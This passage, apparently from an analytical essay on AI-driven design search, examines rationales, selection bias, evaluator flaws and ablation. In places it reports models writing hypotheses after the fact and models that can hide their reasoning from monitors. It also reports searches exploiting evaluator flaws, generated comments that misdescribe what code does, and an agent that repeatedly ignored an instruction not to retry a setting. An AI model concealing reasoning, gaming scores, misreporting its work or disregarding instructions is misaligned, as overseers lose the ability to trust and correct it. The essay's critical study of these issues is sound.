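Lion's search made random changes, but a language model can give a reason for each edit, and often does. This is the best reply to the worry about missing rationales. The model writes its reason before anyone knows the score, so hindsight can't shape it. The search trace can also keep the reasons for failed candidates, which few human teams record. On this view, automated search comes closer to the ideal of Parnas and Clements than people ever did.

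Smith (2026), an independent researcher, tested an unusually thorough version of this idea in *The Little Scientist* by building an agent that had to follow the scientific method. Before each change to its code, the agent had to write a hypothesis and a numerical prediction of the score. Afterwards it had to reconcile the prediction with the result and record what it had learned. Smith made each step compulsory because the model, when simply told to follow the scientific method, wrote hypotheses after the fact, skipped predictions or explained away surprises.

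The agent's task was to find short DNA patterns that proteins bind to. It wrote an algorithm that distinguished real binding regions from shuffled DNA better than STREME, a standard tool. The algorithm scored 0.842 to STREME's 0.803, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and ran 11 times faster. Anyone reading the log would have seen hypotheses, tests and lessons leading to a discovery.

Smith then tested whether the hypotheses had mattered, following a plan registered in advance. The test covered ten versions of the system, most with some part of the method removed, and each version had ten runs of 15 scored attempts. As a baseline, Smith had the same model make about 200 attempts with no chance to learn from earlier ones, and calculated how good the best of 15 would be on average.

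| Version | Average best score after 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Full scientific method | 0.794 |
| Without predictions | 0.843 |
| Without the scientific method | 0.846 |
| Best of 15 independent attempts | 0.846 |
| Without reconciliation | 0.854 |
| Minimal prompt | 0.890 |

The minimal prompt contained only the problem, the evaluation interface, a baseline program and the last attempt. Seven of the ten versions failed to beat independent attempts made with the prompt that omitted the scientific method. The full method did worse than independent attempts and used seven to eight times as many tokens, the units of text a model processes. The agent also predicted scores poorly, with 32 to 61% falling within the predicted range, depending on the version. Most of the wrong predictions were too optimistic, and the predictions didn't improve as a run went on.

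These results come from one task and one model, GLM-4.7. Ten runs per version are enough to separate the full method from the minimal prompt but not to rank most of the versions in between. Smith had registered a prediction that removing parts would not help, so the finding that it did is exploratory. The minimal prompt's advantage also disappeared on 53 real datasets, where the best programs from the full method, the minimal prompt and the independent attempts scored within 0.004 of one another. Opus 5.5's results on TasteVal suggest that stronger models may make better use of hypotheses.

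The scores alone don't prove that the agent's reasons were false, since a true hypothesis can fail to speed up a search. The bad predictions are stronger evidence, because an agent that understood why its edits worked should have got better at predicting their effects. The experiment also shows that reasons can affect a search without improving it. According to Smith, the reconciliation step changed the content of the edits but not their results.

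Training a proposer to explain itself doesn't necessarily make its explanations true. In *Large Language Models as a Universal Searcher for Open-World Automated Machine Learning*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to choose promising designs and write out its reasoning. They rewarded it for picking the best candidate and for putting its reasoning and answer in the right format, but not for giving the real basis for its choice. They nevertheless analyzed thousands of these explanations as evidence of how the model searches. The model received each design only as a string of numbers, and a typical explanation was that a certain digit in a certain position went with high scores. Even if the model did choose this way, such a correlation doesn't explain why the design works.

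More capable proposers may be harder to read in this way. The UK AI Security Institute found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that leading models can increasingly do difficult work without showing their reasoning and, when asked, can better control what their reasoning reveals. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang and colleagues, OpenAI, November 2026) links the capacity for unwritten reasoning to progress in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Neither work is specifically about design search, but if a proposer can weigh considerations without writing them down, a short note above an edit may omit the one that mattered.

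### Telling a cause from a comment

A stated reason can be a cause of the edit, a correct account of why the edit works, or just a plausible comment. A proposer may add a term to an optimizer because it expects the term to reduce noise, when the term actually helps for some other reason. The stated reason then caused the edit but is incorrect. A model may also copy a familiar trick from its training data and then attach the textbook explanation, which is correct but didn't cause the edit. AlphaEvolve's edits to the small image classifier, described earlier, show how people could find out which kind of reason they have. The proposer's stated reason for choosing six blocks and AdamW was that more capacity and regularization would help with unseen images.

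The model writes this reason before the code, so the reason can influence the edits. To test whether it did, researchers can replace it with a different reason, such as that the classifier is too slow, and have the model continue from there many times. If the model still proposes six blocks and AdamW as often as before, the stated reason had little effect on the edits. The test requires replaying the search step with the original prompt and model.

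Whether the reason is correct depends on the classifier, not the proposer. Researchers can ablate each edit separately and check for effects that the stated reason predicts but other explanations don't. If AdamW helps by reducing overfitting, it should narrow the gap between accuracy on training images and accuracy on new ones. If both accuracies rise and the gap stays the same, AdamW probably helps in some other way, such as by speeding up training.

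A reason that fails both tests is just a comment, however sensible it sounds. Another check takes less work and can be applied to a whole search trace. Reviewers all see the code of many edits, but only half of the reviewers see the stated reasons, and everyone predicts which edits will raise the score. If the reasons don't improve the predictions, they probably contain little information about what works.

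This check has to include the failed edits. In the main phase of Smith's original search, only 17 of about 64 scored attempts improved on the best program so far, but the other 47 or so also had hypotheses. Someone who traces the final program back through its successful ancestors will read only the 17 hypotheses that preceded an improvement, and will conclude that the agent knew which edits would work.

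## Hidden dependence on the search space and the evaluator

A search returns the best-scoring candidate among those it reached:

design = the d in R with the highest score s(d)

R is the set of candidates that the search tried. It depends on the search space, the starting program, the proposer and the budget. The score s depends on how the evaluator tested each candidate, including the model size, the data, the metric and the random seed. The winning code usually contains no record of these conditions, so an engineer who copies a discovered optimizer into a new project gets the rule without knowing the conditions under which it scored best.

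Many of these conditions don't matter. An optimizer selected using batches of 256 examples may work just as well with 512. But the code doesn't show which conditions matter, and sometimes people don't know a condition exists.

### Thompson's circuit

*An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics* (Thompson, 1997) describes an experiment, first presented in 1996, in which a search designed an electronic circuit by testing every candidate on a real chip. The chip was a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections software can set. The search used a corner of 10 by 10 cells, which took 1,800 bits to configure. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. This is easy with a clock, but Thompson supplied none. A single cell responds in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times too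 fast to time the tones.

The search kept 50 configurations at a time, tested each for five seconds and bred the next generation mostly from the better ones. After two to three weeks and 5,000 generations, the best circuit's output looked perfect on an oscilloscope.

To see how the circuit worked, Thompson held the outputs of as many cells as possible constant without harming performance. Only 32 cells mattered, and some of those had no wired path to the output. Thompson suspected that they influenced their neighbors through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The chip's designers had meant the cells to do digital logic, but the search had used whatever the transistors happened to do.

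The circuit also depended on temperature. During the search the chip's case stayed within about 5 °C of 31 °C. Thompson warmed it to 43 °C with a light bulb and cooled it to 23.5 °C by opening the laboratory windows, and both times the output began to flicker for one of the tones. Moving the circuit to another region of the same chip lowered its score by about 7%, though 100 more generations there restored perfect performance. Thompson expected problems on a second chip of the same type but didn't try one in this experiment.

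The 1,800 bits describe the circuit completely, and nobody could have read any of this from them.

### What the search could not reach

Thompson's search space contained physical effects that he had not listed. In searches for AI designs, the more common problem is that the space leaves out something important. The result depends on any code that the search is not allowed to change.

In *RLDiscover*, Li, Ge and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite three standard reinforcement learning algorithms, SAC, PPO and DQN, each divided into five components. The winning programs earned higher average rewards than their starting programs on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm. For DQN, however, two obvious things to improve lay outside the five components: how often the agent tries a random action, and how often it refreshes the copy of its network that supplies its learning targets.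 A third possible change was unavailable because the training program never called the component that contained it.

All four winning DQN programs changed how the agent encodes its observations and how it is rewarded for exploring. Li and colleagues point out that the changes are concentrated there because the search had few other places to make them. The pattern therefore doesn't show that these are DQN's weak points.

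The result of a search also depends on the starting program. Li and colleagues ran the SAC search twice on each of nine simulated walking and running tasks, once from their own implementation and once from a stronger public one. On HalfCheetah, a running task, the search from their own code raised the average return by 78%, from 5,094 to 9,054, which was still below the 11,002 that the public code achieved before any search. The search from the public code raised its return only to 11,065. On Ant, a task with a four-legged robot, the search gained 1.4% from one starting program and 27.3% from the other.

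On Walker2d, the search that started from the weaker code finished 16% ahead of the one that started from the stronger code. Across the nine tasks, searching reduced the average gap due to the starting code from 23% to 13%.

### What the evaluator left out

An evaluator can test only a small sample of the situations in which people will use a design. The sample may leave out other kinds of data, larger models or abilities the metric doesn't measure.

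Google DeepMind's FunSearch produced well-known heuristics for bin packing. Items of different sizes arrive one at a time, and a program must immediately put each one into a bin, using as few bins as possible. The standard rule, Best-Fit, chooses the fullest bin that still has room. FunSearch found rules a few lines long that beat Best-Fit on problems like those used in the search.

In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) tested five such heuristics, three from FunSearch and two from a later system, on 6,064 problems from 12 other datasets. One of them, FSW, came from a search on item sizes drawn from a Weibull distribution, which resembles the sizes in many real scheduling problems. On problems with 5,000 items from that distribution, FSW used 0.69% more bins than the theoretical minimum, compared with 4.14% for Best-Fit. Across the 12 datasets, its score for excess bins was 113.21,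 compared with 5.85 for Best-Fit. FSW was the worst of the ten heuristics tested on every dataset, including one whose items came from a Weibull distribution with different settings.

The other evolved heuristics did better. One from a search on evenly spread item sizes came second overall, behind Best-Fit, and another came fourth. Sim and colleagues also retuned the numbers in the heuristics, which changed the overall results by at most 2.5%. They suggested that no amount of tuning could fix such specialized rules. But they tuned on the same kinds of data as the original searches, so they didn't test whether other numbers would suit other data.

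A language model with standard attention compares each token with all earlier ones, so computation grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead keeps a fixed-size summary, so computation grows in proportion to the length. *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) described ASI-Arch, a system that searched for linear attention architectures by training 1,773 candidates with 20 million parameters each. Of these, 1,350 passed the first filter. The team retrained about 150 of them at 340 million parameters and called 105 state of the art. Five reached a final test at 1.3 billion parameters.

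Among the 105 designs that passed the first filter, the published benchmark scores at 20 million parameters were almost no guide to which design would be best at 340 million. The ten designs with the highest average scores at the smaller size averaged 43.45% at the larger one, the same as all 105 together. HyenaMAFR, the best design at 20 million parameters, ranked below 66 others at 340 million, and the best design at 340 million had scored 3.7 points below HyenaMAFR at 20 million. The filter may still have been useful, because the published scores omit the designs that failed it and every design that passed beat a strong human baseline at 340 million.

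The larger tests were also short. The 340-million-parameter models trained on a billion tokens, about three per parameter. At 1.3 billion parameters, the best design beat DeltaNet, the search's starting architecture, by an average of 0.97 points across 14 benchmarks, while Mamba2, a human design, beat DeltaNet by 0.34. Xu and colleagues gave no error ranges. On BoolQ, one of the benchmarks, the eight models compared ranged from 54% to 63%. A seven-point change on BoolQ alone moves the average by half a point.

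The first version of the paper was titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. A post on the forum LessWrong, *A Breif Look Into An Automated Architecture*, called the paper's tone "pure hype" but the engineering real, and predicted that some of the architectures would be duds. A follow-up, *ASI-Evolve* (2026), reports the same 1,773 rounds but describes the 105 designs more modestly, as surpassing DeltaNet.

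*Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (Liu, An and colleagues, October 2026) measured how the choice of metric changes the design. One search scored candidates on text prediction, common-sense questions and retrieval (finding a fact planted in a long text), and another scored them on text prediction alone. The second search's winner was much better at one of the two prediction tests, but it scored 42.25% on common-sense questions, below the first search's winner (43.29%) and the human design from which both searches started (43.60%).

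Even a metric the evaluator includes can measure less than its name suggests. To save time, the first search measured retrieval by giving the model the correct answer so far and checking how it continued. By this measure, the winning architecture improved retrieval from 29% to 50%. When models of the same size had to produce the answers themselves, retrieval improved from 26% to 30%, and at 1.3 billion parameters it improved from 66.9% to 67.3%. However, the winner's advantage on common-sense questions grew with scale, so a small, fast evaluator can also understate the winner's advantage.

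One third of ASI-Arch's score came from a language model's rating of each design's elegance, novelty and efficiency. Xu and colleagues deliberately limited how much large gains in the measured results could add to the score, so this rating counted for more as the search went on. Someone reading one of the later architectures can't tell which parts are there because they work and which because they raised the model's rating.

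### Selection on noise

Scores vary by chance, and picking the highest score means picking a lucky one. Suppose that 1,000 candidates are equally good and that random seeds give their scores a standard deviation of 0.2 points. The probability that one score falls less than x standard deviations above the true value is Φ(x), the cumulative normal distribution. The probability that all N scores do so is Φ(x) multiplied by itself N times:

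P(highest score is below x) = Φ(x)^N

For N = 1,000, this probability reaches one half when x is 3.20. The average highest score is slightly greater, at 3.24 standard deviations, so the winner appears about 0.65 points better than it is.

| Equally good candidates | Winner's expected lead, in standard deviations | Lead when the standard deviation is 0.2 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 |
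| 100 | 2.51 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 0.65 |

For comparison, 0.65 points is nearly twice Mamba2's whole advantage over DeltaNet in ASI-Arch's final test.

Engineers can remove this bias by training the winner again with fresh seeds and reporting only the new score. The new seeds were not used to pick the winner, so the new score is right on average. A single rerun varies by 0.2 points, but the average of five varies by 0.09. The bias returns if engineers rerun ten equally good finalists five times each and report the best average, which will be about 0.14 points too high.

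Real candidates differ in quality, so the winner is usually better than average as well as lucky. If true quality and measurement noise each have a standard deviation of 0.2 points, the scores have a standard deviation of 0.28, and the best of 1,000 candidates scores about 0.92 points above the average, with half of that lead due to better quality on average.

Li and colleagues saw this effect when they retrained nine of their winning programs. Seven scored lower than when the search had selected them, by up to 0.071 on a scale that normally runs from 0 to 1, and two scored higher. Even the new score can mislead when it comes from only a few seeds. On a task in which a robot arm picks up and places an object, one winning program is reported as a 141-fold improvement. Its three training runs scored 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9, so two of them fell below the starting program's average of 6.8. Li and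 colleagues acknowledge that such a program "sometimes trains".

Retraining a design with new random seeds removes the luck that comes from seeds, but not the luck that comes from the choice of test questions. ASI-Arch scored its small models on 500 questions from each benchmark. With seven benchmarks and accuracy near 37%, the choice of questions alone can shift the average by about 0.8 points. A design that happens to suit those questions will keep its advantage through repeated retraining until the questions change.

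### The proposer's habits

A search can try only what its proposer suggests, even if the search space permits much more. Language models learn what to suggest from existing research, and they tend to return to the same ideas.

Xu and colleagues had a language model trace each component of ASI-Arch's designs to its source. About 52% came from a library of human papers that the system could consult, 38% from its own earlier experiments and 10% from neither. Among the 105 best designs, only 6.6% of the ideas were original. These designs relied mostly on gates and convolutions, both long familiar to researchers, and most of their names contain "Gate", "Router" or "Fusion". Xu and colleagues regard this as sensible in a specialized field, which may be right. It also means that the 1,773 experiments explored a much smaller region than a reader might assume from their number.

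Liu and colleagues tested whether the habit can be broken. They ran 16 agents on the same model, GPT-6 Astra, and gave each one the background of a different discipline, such as Bayesian filtering or dynamical systems. The search found its best design in round 68 of 80 with these backgrounds and in round 22 without them, and the design found without them had about half the advantage over the baseline. Each version ran only once, so luck may explain some of the difference.

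The proposer's habits also affect how much we can conclude when separate searches agree. Standard SAC trains one of its networks to reduce the squared error, which weights large errors heavily. Li and colleagues found a loss that limits this weight in 16 of 17 winning SAC programs, all five PPO programs and three of four DQN programs. They take this agreement as a sign of a real weakness in the standard algorithms.

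But one such loss, the Huber loss, was already in the best-known DQN paper of 2015, and a language model trained on the literature would be likely to suggest it every time. The searches are therefore less independent than they look. The new losses did have to score well to survive, so the model's tendency to suggest familiar losses can't be the whole explanation. Repeating the searches with a different language model, or with random edits like those that produced Lion, would help show how much of the result comes from that tendency.

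### Flaws in the evaluator

An evaluator can also give high scores to designs that don't do the job. Thompson's first evaluator rewarded circuits for producing different average voltages during the two tones. A wire that copies the input to the output should have scored zero, because both tones are at high voltage half the time. But the measuring equipment gave slightly different readings for the two tones, by about 0.7% judging from the correction Thompson later applied. That was enough for the search to get stuck on these useless circuits. Thompson fixed this by rescaling the two readings so that a plain wire scored exactly zero.

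Such accidents become more likely as more candidates are tried. If one candidate in 1,000 happens to exploit a flaw, a person who tries ten ideas has a 1% chance of finding such a candidate, while a search that tries 1,000 has a 63% chance. The search then keeps the candidate because of its high score and builds on it.

In architecture search, the classic flaw is that a model can see the words it is supposed to predict. To guard against this, ASI-Arch's designers checked that changing later words did not alter the model's internal state at earlier ones, and they discarded any architecture whose loss was more than 10% below DeltaNet's. The second rule adds a hidden condition, because it would also have discarded a real improvement that large.

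Li and colleagues audited every winning program they reported. They reloaded each one, confirmed that all five components were present, compared the code with the starting program and checked that the score could be reproduced. They also read the programs for cheating, such as changes to settings that the search was not supposed to touch. All 26 passed, but because they report only programs that passed, the audit doesn't show how often the search produced programs that cheated.

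It did show that the winning programs differed from what their scores and comments suggested:

- **Unchanged parts.** Three of the five components in the SAC winner for Ant were the same as in the starting program. In the winner for Hopper, a one-legged robot, the component for encouraging exploration returned the reward unaltered.
- **Code that never runs.** All four DQN winners contained mechanisms that the training program could not reach. In three of them, the explanatory comment presented one of these mechanisms as the main change.
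- **A reversed sign.** PPO normally rewards an agent for keeping its actions varied. The PPO winner for Hopper penalized it instead, and still beat the starting program by 84%.
- **Features built for one task.** In the robot-arm and driving tasks, every winner rewrote the agent's raw observations into quantities such as distances to particular objects. This works only if the observations arrive in the expected order.

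The rules of the search allow the last of these, and it helps on the task. But a program that assumes particular positions for the numbers in its input is not a general learning algorithm, and its score doesn't show this.

### Held-out tests and human habits

One reply is that ordinary testing will catch most of these problems. A held-out test evaluates a design on cases or conditions that the search never used for selection. Sim and colleagues discovered that FSW failed on other data by testing it on that data, and they needed no record of FunSearch's reasoning to do so.

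Li and colleagues had similar success when they trained agents on nine tasks with four winning programs, each found by searching on just one task. Three of the programs beat the baseline on six or seven of the eight unfamiliar tasks. The fourth, from a search on Walker2d, beat it on only two, and its score on a task with a four-legged robot fell from 0.93 to 0.26. A possible reason, visible in the code, is that this program changed its behavior after fixed numbers of training steps, whereas one of the three that transferred well used the fraction of training completed.

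Held-out results can be harder to interpret than these. ASI-Arch's five finalists beat DeltaNet by an average of 0.77 points on the benchmarks used in the search and by 0.29 on six new ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that the gains are not a product of overfitting, though a skeptic could object that the advantage shrank by more than half. The new benchmarks may simply favor DeltaNet, in which case we can infer little about the search from the smaller gain. Mamba2, which the search did not design, also did worse relative to DeltaNet on the new benchmarks, going from 0.71 points ahead to 0.13 behind.

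Mamba2's result also fits a second reply, that human researchers tune their designs to popular benchmarks too. Several benchmarks in the first group are standard in the field, and architecture designers see results on them constantly. Readers can calculate how much of a reported gain is luck when a search is logged, but not when people design the architecture, because they rarely publish how many variants they tried. Humans' advantage from testing fewer candidates is also smaller than it looks, since going from 10 candidates to 1,000 only doubles the selection bias.

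Both replies are largely right, so the difference isn't simply that people are careful and searches are careless. But people usually do know more about the conditions their designs need. Thompson explains that engineers divide a circuit into parts and restrict how the parts can affect one another so that they can analyze it. These restrictions waste some of what the silicon can do, but an engineer who times a circuit with a clock knows that it depends on the clock, and would never have relied on a cell that wasn't connected to anything.

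### Conditions that nobody thinks to vary

A held-out test can vary only the conditions that someone has thought of. Thompson had reason to test his circuit at different temperatures because it had no clock and could keep time only through the physical behavior of its components, which changes with heat. Someone who took the circuit for ordinary digital logic would have had no reason to vary the temperature.

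Testing every combination is rarely possible. Ten conditions with two settings each give 1,024 combinations, and testing a training recipe could mean training a model for each one. Thompson planned to make later circuits more robust by testing each candidate on about ten chips from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. He warned that this might not be enough because it couldn't cover every combination.

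A record of the search helps narrow down what a design might depend on, because it shows which settings stayed the same throughout. ASI-Arch trained all its models with the optimizer AdamW, in batches of 256, on educational web pages cut into stretches of 2,048 tokens. An engineer who wants to use one of the 105 architectures with a different optimizer, or on documents of 100,000 tokens, can see from these settings, but not from the architecture's code alone, that the search never tested it that way.

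The record of a design process is less useful for identifying conditions that nobody controlled or noticed. A log of Thompson's experiment would have listed every circuit's 1,800 bits and score, but not the room temperature.

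## Finding faults in a design nobody planned

When a discovered design fails in conditions that the search never tested, someone has to find the fault and repair it. To debug a program, an engineer needs to know what the program should do, which part is at fault, and what else will break if that part changes. Suppose a payroll program pays an employee twice in one month, when the company's rules allow only one payment. The engineer traces the second payment to a function that reads the same timesheet twice, then checks which reports also use that function before changing it.

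A search provides much less of this information. The evaluator's score is the only statement of what a discovered optimizer should do. If the optimizer trains a new kind of model slowly, nobody can say whether it is broken or was never meant for that model. Nobody divided the code into parts with separate jobs, so it may not be possible to trace a symptom to any particular line.

An odd line of code may be a mistake, a leftover or essential. In Lion's original program, the overwritten sign was a leftover. The program also ignores the size of the slopes, which looks like a mistake but is essential. Li and colleagues' winning program for the one-legged robot penalizes varied actions instead of rewarding them, and this is harder to judge. The reversed sign may have produced the program's gain, or other changes may have produced it despite the sign, so restoring the usual sign could improve the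 program or ruin it.

### Debugging weights and debugging designs

Code is still easier to inspect than a file of weights, which has no lines to step through. An engineer can run a short optimizer one line at a time and check every intermediate value. Google gave "debuggability" as one reason for choosing code over a neural network in a scheduling system.

However, experiments on weights take much less time and computation. A researcher can find out what a neuron contributes by setting its output to zero and running the network again, which takes seconds. Finding out what one line of an optimizer contributes requires removing the line and training a new network.

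Repairing a trained network also differs from repairing an optimizer. Engineers often correct a network by training it further on examples of the right behavior, without locating the cause of the fault. This may have side effects, but it changes the model people are using. Correcting an optimizer does not change the models engineers have already trained with it.

### What an ablation can miss

An ablation removes or reverts one part of a design to measure what that part contributes. Engineers usually start from the finished training recipe and remove one change at a time, with a new training run for each. If the changes don't affect one another, this shows how much each one contributes.

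Suppose a search adds two changes, A and B, to a recipe with a loss of 3.00, and an engineer trains a model with each combination.

| Recipe | Loss | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.00 | 0 |
| A only | 3.01 | −0.01 |
| B only | 3.01 | −0.01 |
| A and B | 2.97 | 0.03 |

Each change does slight harm alone, but the pair helps. A might be a higher learning rate that makes training unstable, and B a limit on the step size that prevents the instability but slows training at the old rate. Removing either change from the full recipe raises the loss from 2.97 to 3.01, so each appears to be worth 0.04. The two effects sum to 0.08, although the recipe gained only 0.03. The ablation has counted the interaction, the part of the gain that needs both changes, twice:

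interaction = 0.03 − (−0.01) − (−0.01) = 0.05

The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint gain, avoids the double counting. It averages what a change contributes over every order in which someone could add the changes. A contributes −0.01 if the engineer adds it first and 0.04 if the engineer adds it after B:

Shapley value of A = (−0.01 + 0.04) / 2 = 0.015

B also gets 0.015, and the two values sum to the true gain of 0.03. This divides the credit fairly but is a poor guide to editing the recipe, because removing A lowers performance by 0.04, not 0.015, and adding A to the baseline makes the model worse.

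Redundant changes cause the opposite error. Suppose changes C and D prevent the same instability, so that either one lowers the loss to 2.97 and having both lowers it no further. Removing just one of them then leaves the loss unchanged. An engineer who tests each removal separately, concludes that both changes are leftovers, and deletes them loses the whole gain.

The engineer would have to test every combination of changes to find every interaction. Twenty changes have 2^20, or 1,048,576, combinations, which would take one chip about ten years at five minutes per training run. Removing each change separately takes only 20 runs beyond the full recipe, but it can't show which changes depend on each other.

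### Estimating interactions with HyperSHAP

Wever, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *HyperSHAP*, apply Shapley values to hyperparameters, the settings of a training run. Their method compares a default configuration with a tuned one. For any subset of the settings, it takes the tuned values for that subset and the default values for the rest, and scores the mixture. The interaction for a group of changes S is then

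m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |L|) · v(L), summed over every subset L of S

where v(L) is the score with only the changes in L, and |S| and |L| are the numbers of changes in each group. For a pair, this is the calculation that gave 0.05 above. The Shapley value of a change is its own effect plus an equal share of every interaction it belongs to. For A, that is −0.01 + 0.05/2, which is again 0.015.

To avoid training a model for every mixture, Wever and colleagues propose a surrogate, a statistical model that needs little compute. It learns from configurations already tested and predicts the scores of others. They also summarize the results using only small groups of settings. In the tuning problems they examined, groups of up to three settings explained nearly all the differences in score, and twenty changes form only 1,350 such groups.

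An example from Wever and colleagues shows why an ablation of the winning configuration isn't enough. For a transformer language model, the ablation attributed most of the improvement to the initial learning rate. Wever and colleagues then calculated how much the tuner could have gained by adjusting each setting freely. Momentum was as important as the learning rate, and the two had a negative interaction, meaning they were partly interchangeable. The tuner had happened to use the learning rate. An engineer who can't change the learning rate could try momentum instead, but would not learn this from the ablation.

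Surrogates are less reliable for interactions between settings than for single settings. Wever and colleagues examined the surrogate inside SMAC, a widely used tuning program, at several points in a search of about 6,000 evaluations. The surrogate identified the most important settings early but needed many more evaluations to learn how they interacted.

HyperSHAP also relies on mixing the settings freely. Any learning rate can go with any batch size, but edits to code may not combine this way. If one edit rewrites a function that an earlier edit created, the later edit can't work without the earlier one. Engineers would have to treat the two as a single change.

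### Autoresearch on a small language model

In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy, a founding employee of OpenAI, released autoresearch, a loop in which an AI agent improves a 630-line training script. The agent edits the script, trains a small language model for five minutes and keeps the edit if the loss on unseen text falls. Otherwise it restores the previous version. VentureBeat reports that 126 experiments in one night cut the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697 bits per byte, a measure of how well the model predicts text.

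Karpathy then ran the agent for two days on a 12-layer version of nanochat, his open-source language model. By his account, the agent tried about 700 changes and found 20 that helped (Kahn, *'The Karpathy Loop'*, 2026). According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), applying them to a larger, 24-layer model cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, from 2.02 hours to 1.80, or about 11%. For comparison, the leaderboard on GitHub's *nanochat* page shows that people had just cut the time from 2.76 hours to 2.02 by switching training datasets.

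gu-log adds that the 20 improvements were additive, meaning that their separate gains add up to the joint gain. If this holds exactly, 20 ablations are enough to find what each change is worth, and engineers can remove any of them without affecting the others. But The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now the bottleneck in AI research* describes adjustments that interact in ways a person could easily miss. The Decoder is discussing a single night's run, so the two accounts may concern different changes.

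A loop that tests one edit at a time also tends to select changes that don't depend on later ones. It would have rejected A and B in the example above, because each raises the loss on its own, unless the agent had made both in the same edit. Commenters on Hacker News discussed a version with 16 chips, in which the agent ran about a dozen experiments at once and could detect interactions more easily. This kind of search may find better recipes, but they will be harder to analyze one change at a time.

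Autoresearch can also find faults that people overlooked. In *Auto-research*, adlrocha recounts that the agent improved the model by regularizing nanochat's value embeddings, which are extra vectors the model looks up for each token. Skilled researchers had maintained the code for months without doing this. They could recognize the omission as an oversight because they knew what regularization was for.

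The biggest gain in the same run, which came from halving the batch size, is harder to interpret. Garry's List reproduces the results of the run's 83 experiments, with a note beside this change that it allows more training steps. Extra steps may be worth more within a five-minute limit than in a longer run. A setting like this could be a real improvement or a product of the time limit, and only longer runs can show which.

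The nanochat project has rules that partly make up for missing intentions. Changes must work at every model depth, not just the one where someone found them. Its documentation on Mintlify also requires code to be readable and not "too esoteric or hacky", and contributors must declare any parts that a language model largely wrote and that they don't fully understand.

### Whether free code editing is worth the trouble

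A recipe is easier to debug if the search may change only a fixed list of settings. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tested how much this restriction reduces performance. They extracted 14 settings from Karpathy's script, including the depth, batch sizes and learning rates, and compared nine methods with 24 hours of training time and three seeds each.

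All the methods started from a loss of about 0.991. TPE, an older statistical method, reached 0.9768 on average by changing only the 14 settings. An agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which could rewrite the whole script, reached 0.9770. Their standard deviations across seeds were 0.0019 and 0.0027, so the two are effectively tied. Centaur, a hybrid in which Opus 4.6 could override a statistical optimizer on 30% of trials, had the best average, 0.9739. It also changed only the 14 settings.

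On this task, free editing made the result harder to debug without making it better. Newer models may use that freedom better. Karpathy reported on Hacker News that a second round of autoresearch cut nanochat's time from 1.80 hours to 1.65, partly through new architecture code. After he told the agent to look for ideas in a related project, it added a "smear gate" and a new skip connection, which a search over the 14 settings could not have found.

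Even within a fixed list, the effects of changes made together are hard to separate. In trial 136 of one Centaur search, the statistical optimizer proposed a configuration and the language model overrode at least four of its settings: the attention pattern, two batch sizes and a learning rate. This gave the best result so far. Ferreira and colleagues give sensible reasons for the overrides, such as saving memory with short attention windows and using batch sizes that are powers of two, which chips handle efficiently. But the search never ran the original proposal, so we can't tell from this trial whether the overrides helped or which one mattered. Testing the other 15 combinations of proposed and overridden values for these four settings would take 75 minutes.

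### Twelve weeks of autoresearch at Amazon

Chandran, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *AutoResearch at Production Scale*, describe what happens when experiments take much longer. Over twelve weeks, they ran more than 220 experiments on two parts of Amazon's book recommendation system. In the part that needed more computing, each run took 9 to 19 hours on several chips. The agent was improving a program that represents each book as 128 numbers, so that the system can show customers books similar to one they bought.

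Recall@6 measures how often the six most similar books include the customer's next purchase. Engineers had reached 3.79% after four engineer-weeks. The agents' best program reached 6.90% on its best evaluation date and averaged 6.18% over 11 dates. These results come from past purchases, and trials with customers were still under way.

A single agent that rewrote the script had stalled at 4.17%. The best score rose to 5.48% after the team added a second agent to correct the code before each run, and to 6.90% after they added a third to suggest a new direction whenever progress stopped. Chandran and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the campaign without one of the agents. They added the agents in only one order, and each later score came after more experiments, which they acknowledge may explain some of the gain.

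The agent's changes were sometimes hard to separate too. During an experiment on a new loss function, it noticed that about 83% of books had no representation, because no purchase records linked them to other books. Without being asked, it added a fallback that represented these books using their text, which extended coverage to the whole catalog. The run therefore changed both the loss function and the way most of the catalog was represented. Because coverage and recall trade off against each other, the run's recall alone can't show whether the new loss function worked.

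In its first review, the code-checking agent corrected 14 bugs, including memory errors, layers that did nothing and a fault that would have run an eight-chip job on one chip for more than ten hours. General engineering knowledge, such as the rule that a job reserving eight chips should use all eight, was enough to identify these faults. The final jump in recall came from combining two ways of summarizing a book's neighbors, and a reviewer has no comparable rule for checking whether that combination contains a mistake.

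Amazon's cheaper system sorted books into a hierarchy of clusters and scored them by how similar the books in each cluster were. The agent raised the score by creating more and smaller clusters, until the deepest levels contained single books. An ablation using this score would have made the extra clusters look valuable, because removing them would have lowered it. People recognized the fault because they knew customers were supposed to browse the hierarchy, and they added a constraint and further measures.

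The agents also had trouble learning which changes were safe. Changing one setting in the cheaper system lowered the score from 0.562 to 0.503, and the agent had treated that change as no riskier than any other. It tried at least six times to train for 100 passes through the data, although it had been instructed not to try this again because it caused overfitting. Ferreira and colleagues saw a similar problem with a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B. Two methods that used it had access to records of every earlier crash, yet 48% and 61% of their trials ran out of memory, compared with 56% for random guesses and 11% for TPE.

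### A network redesigned during its own training

All these ablations depend on the design staying the same throughout a training run. doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026), the company's own account of early results from November, describes an agent that redesigns a network while the network is still learning.

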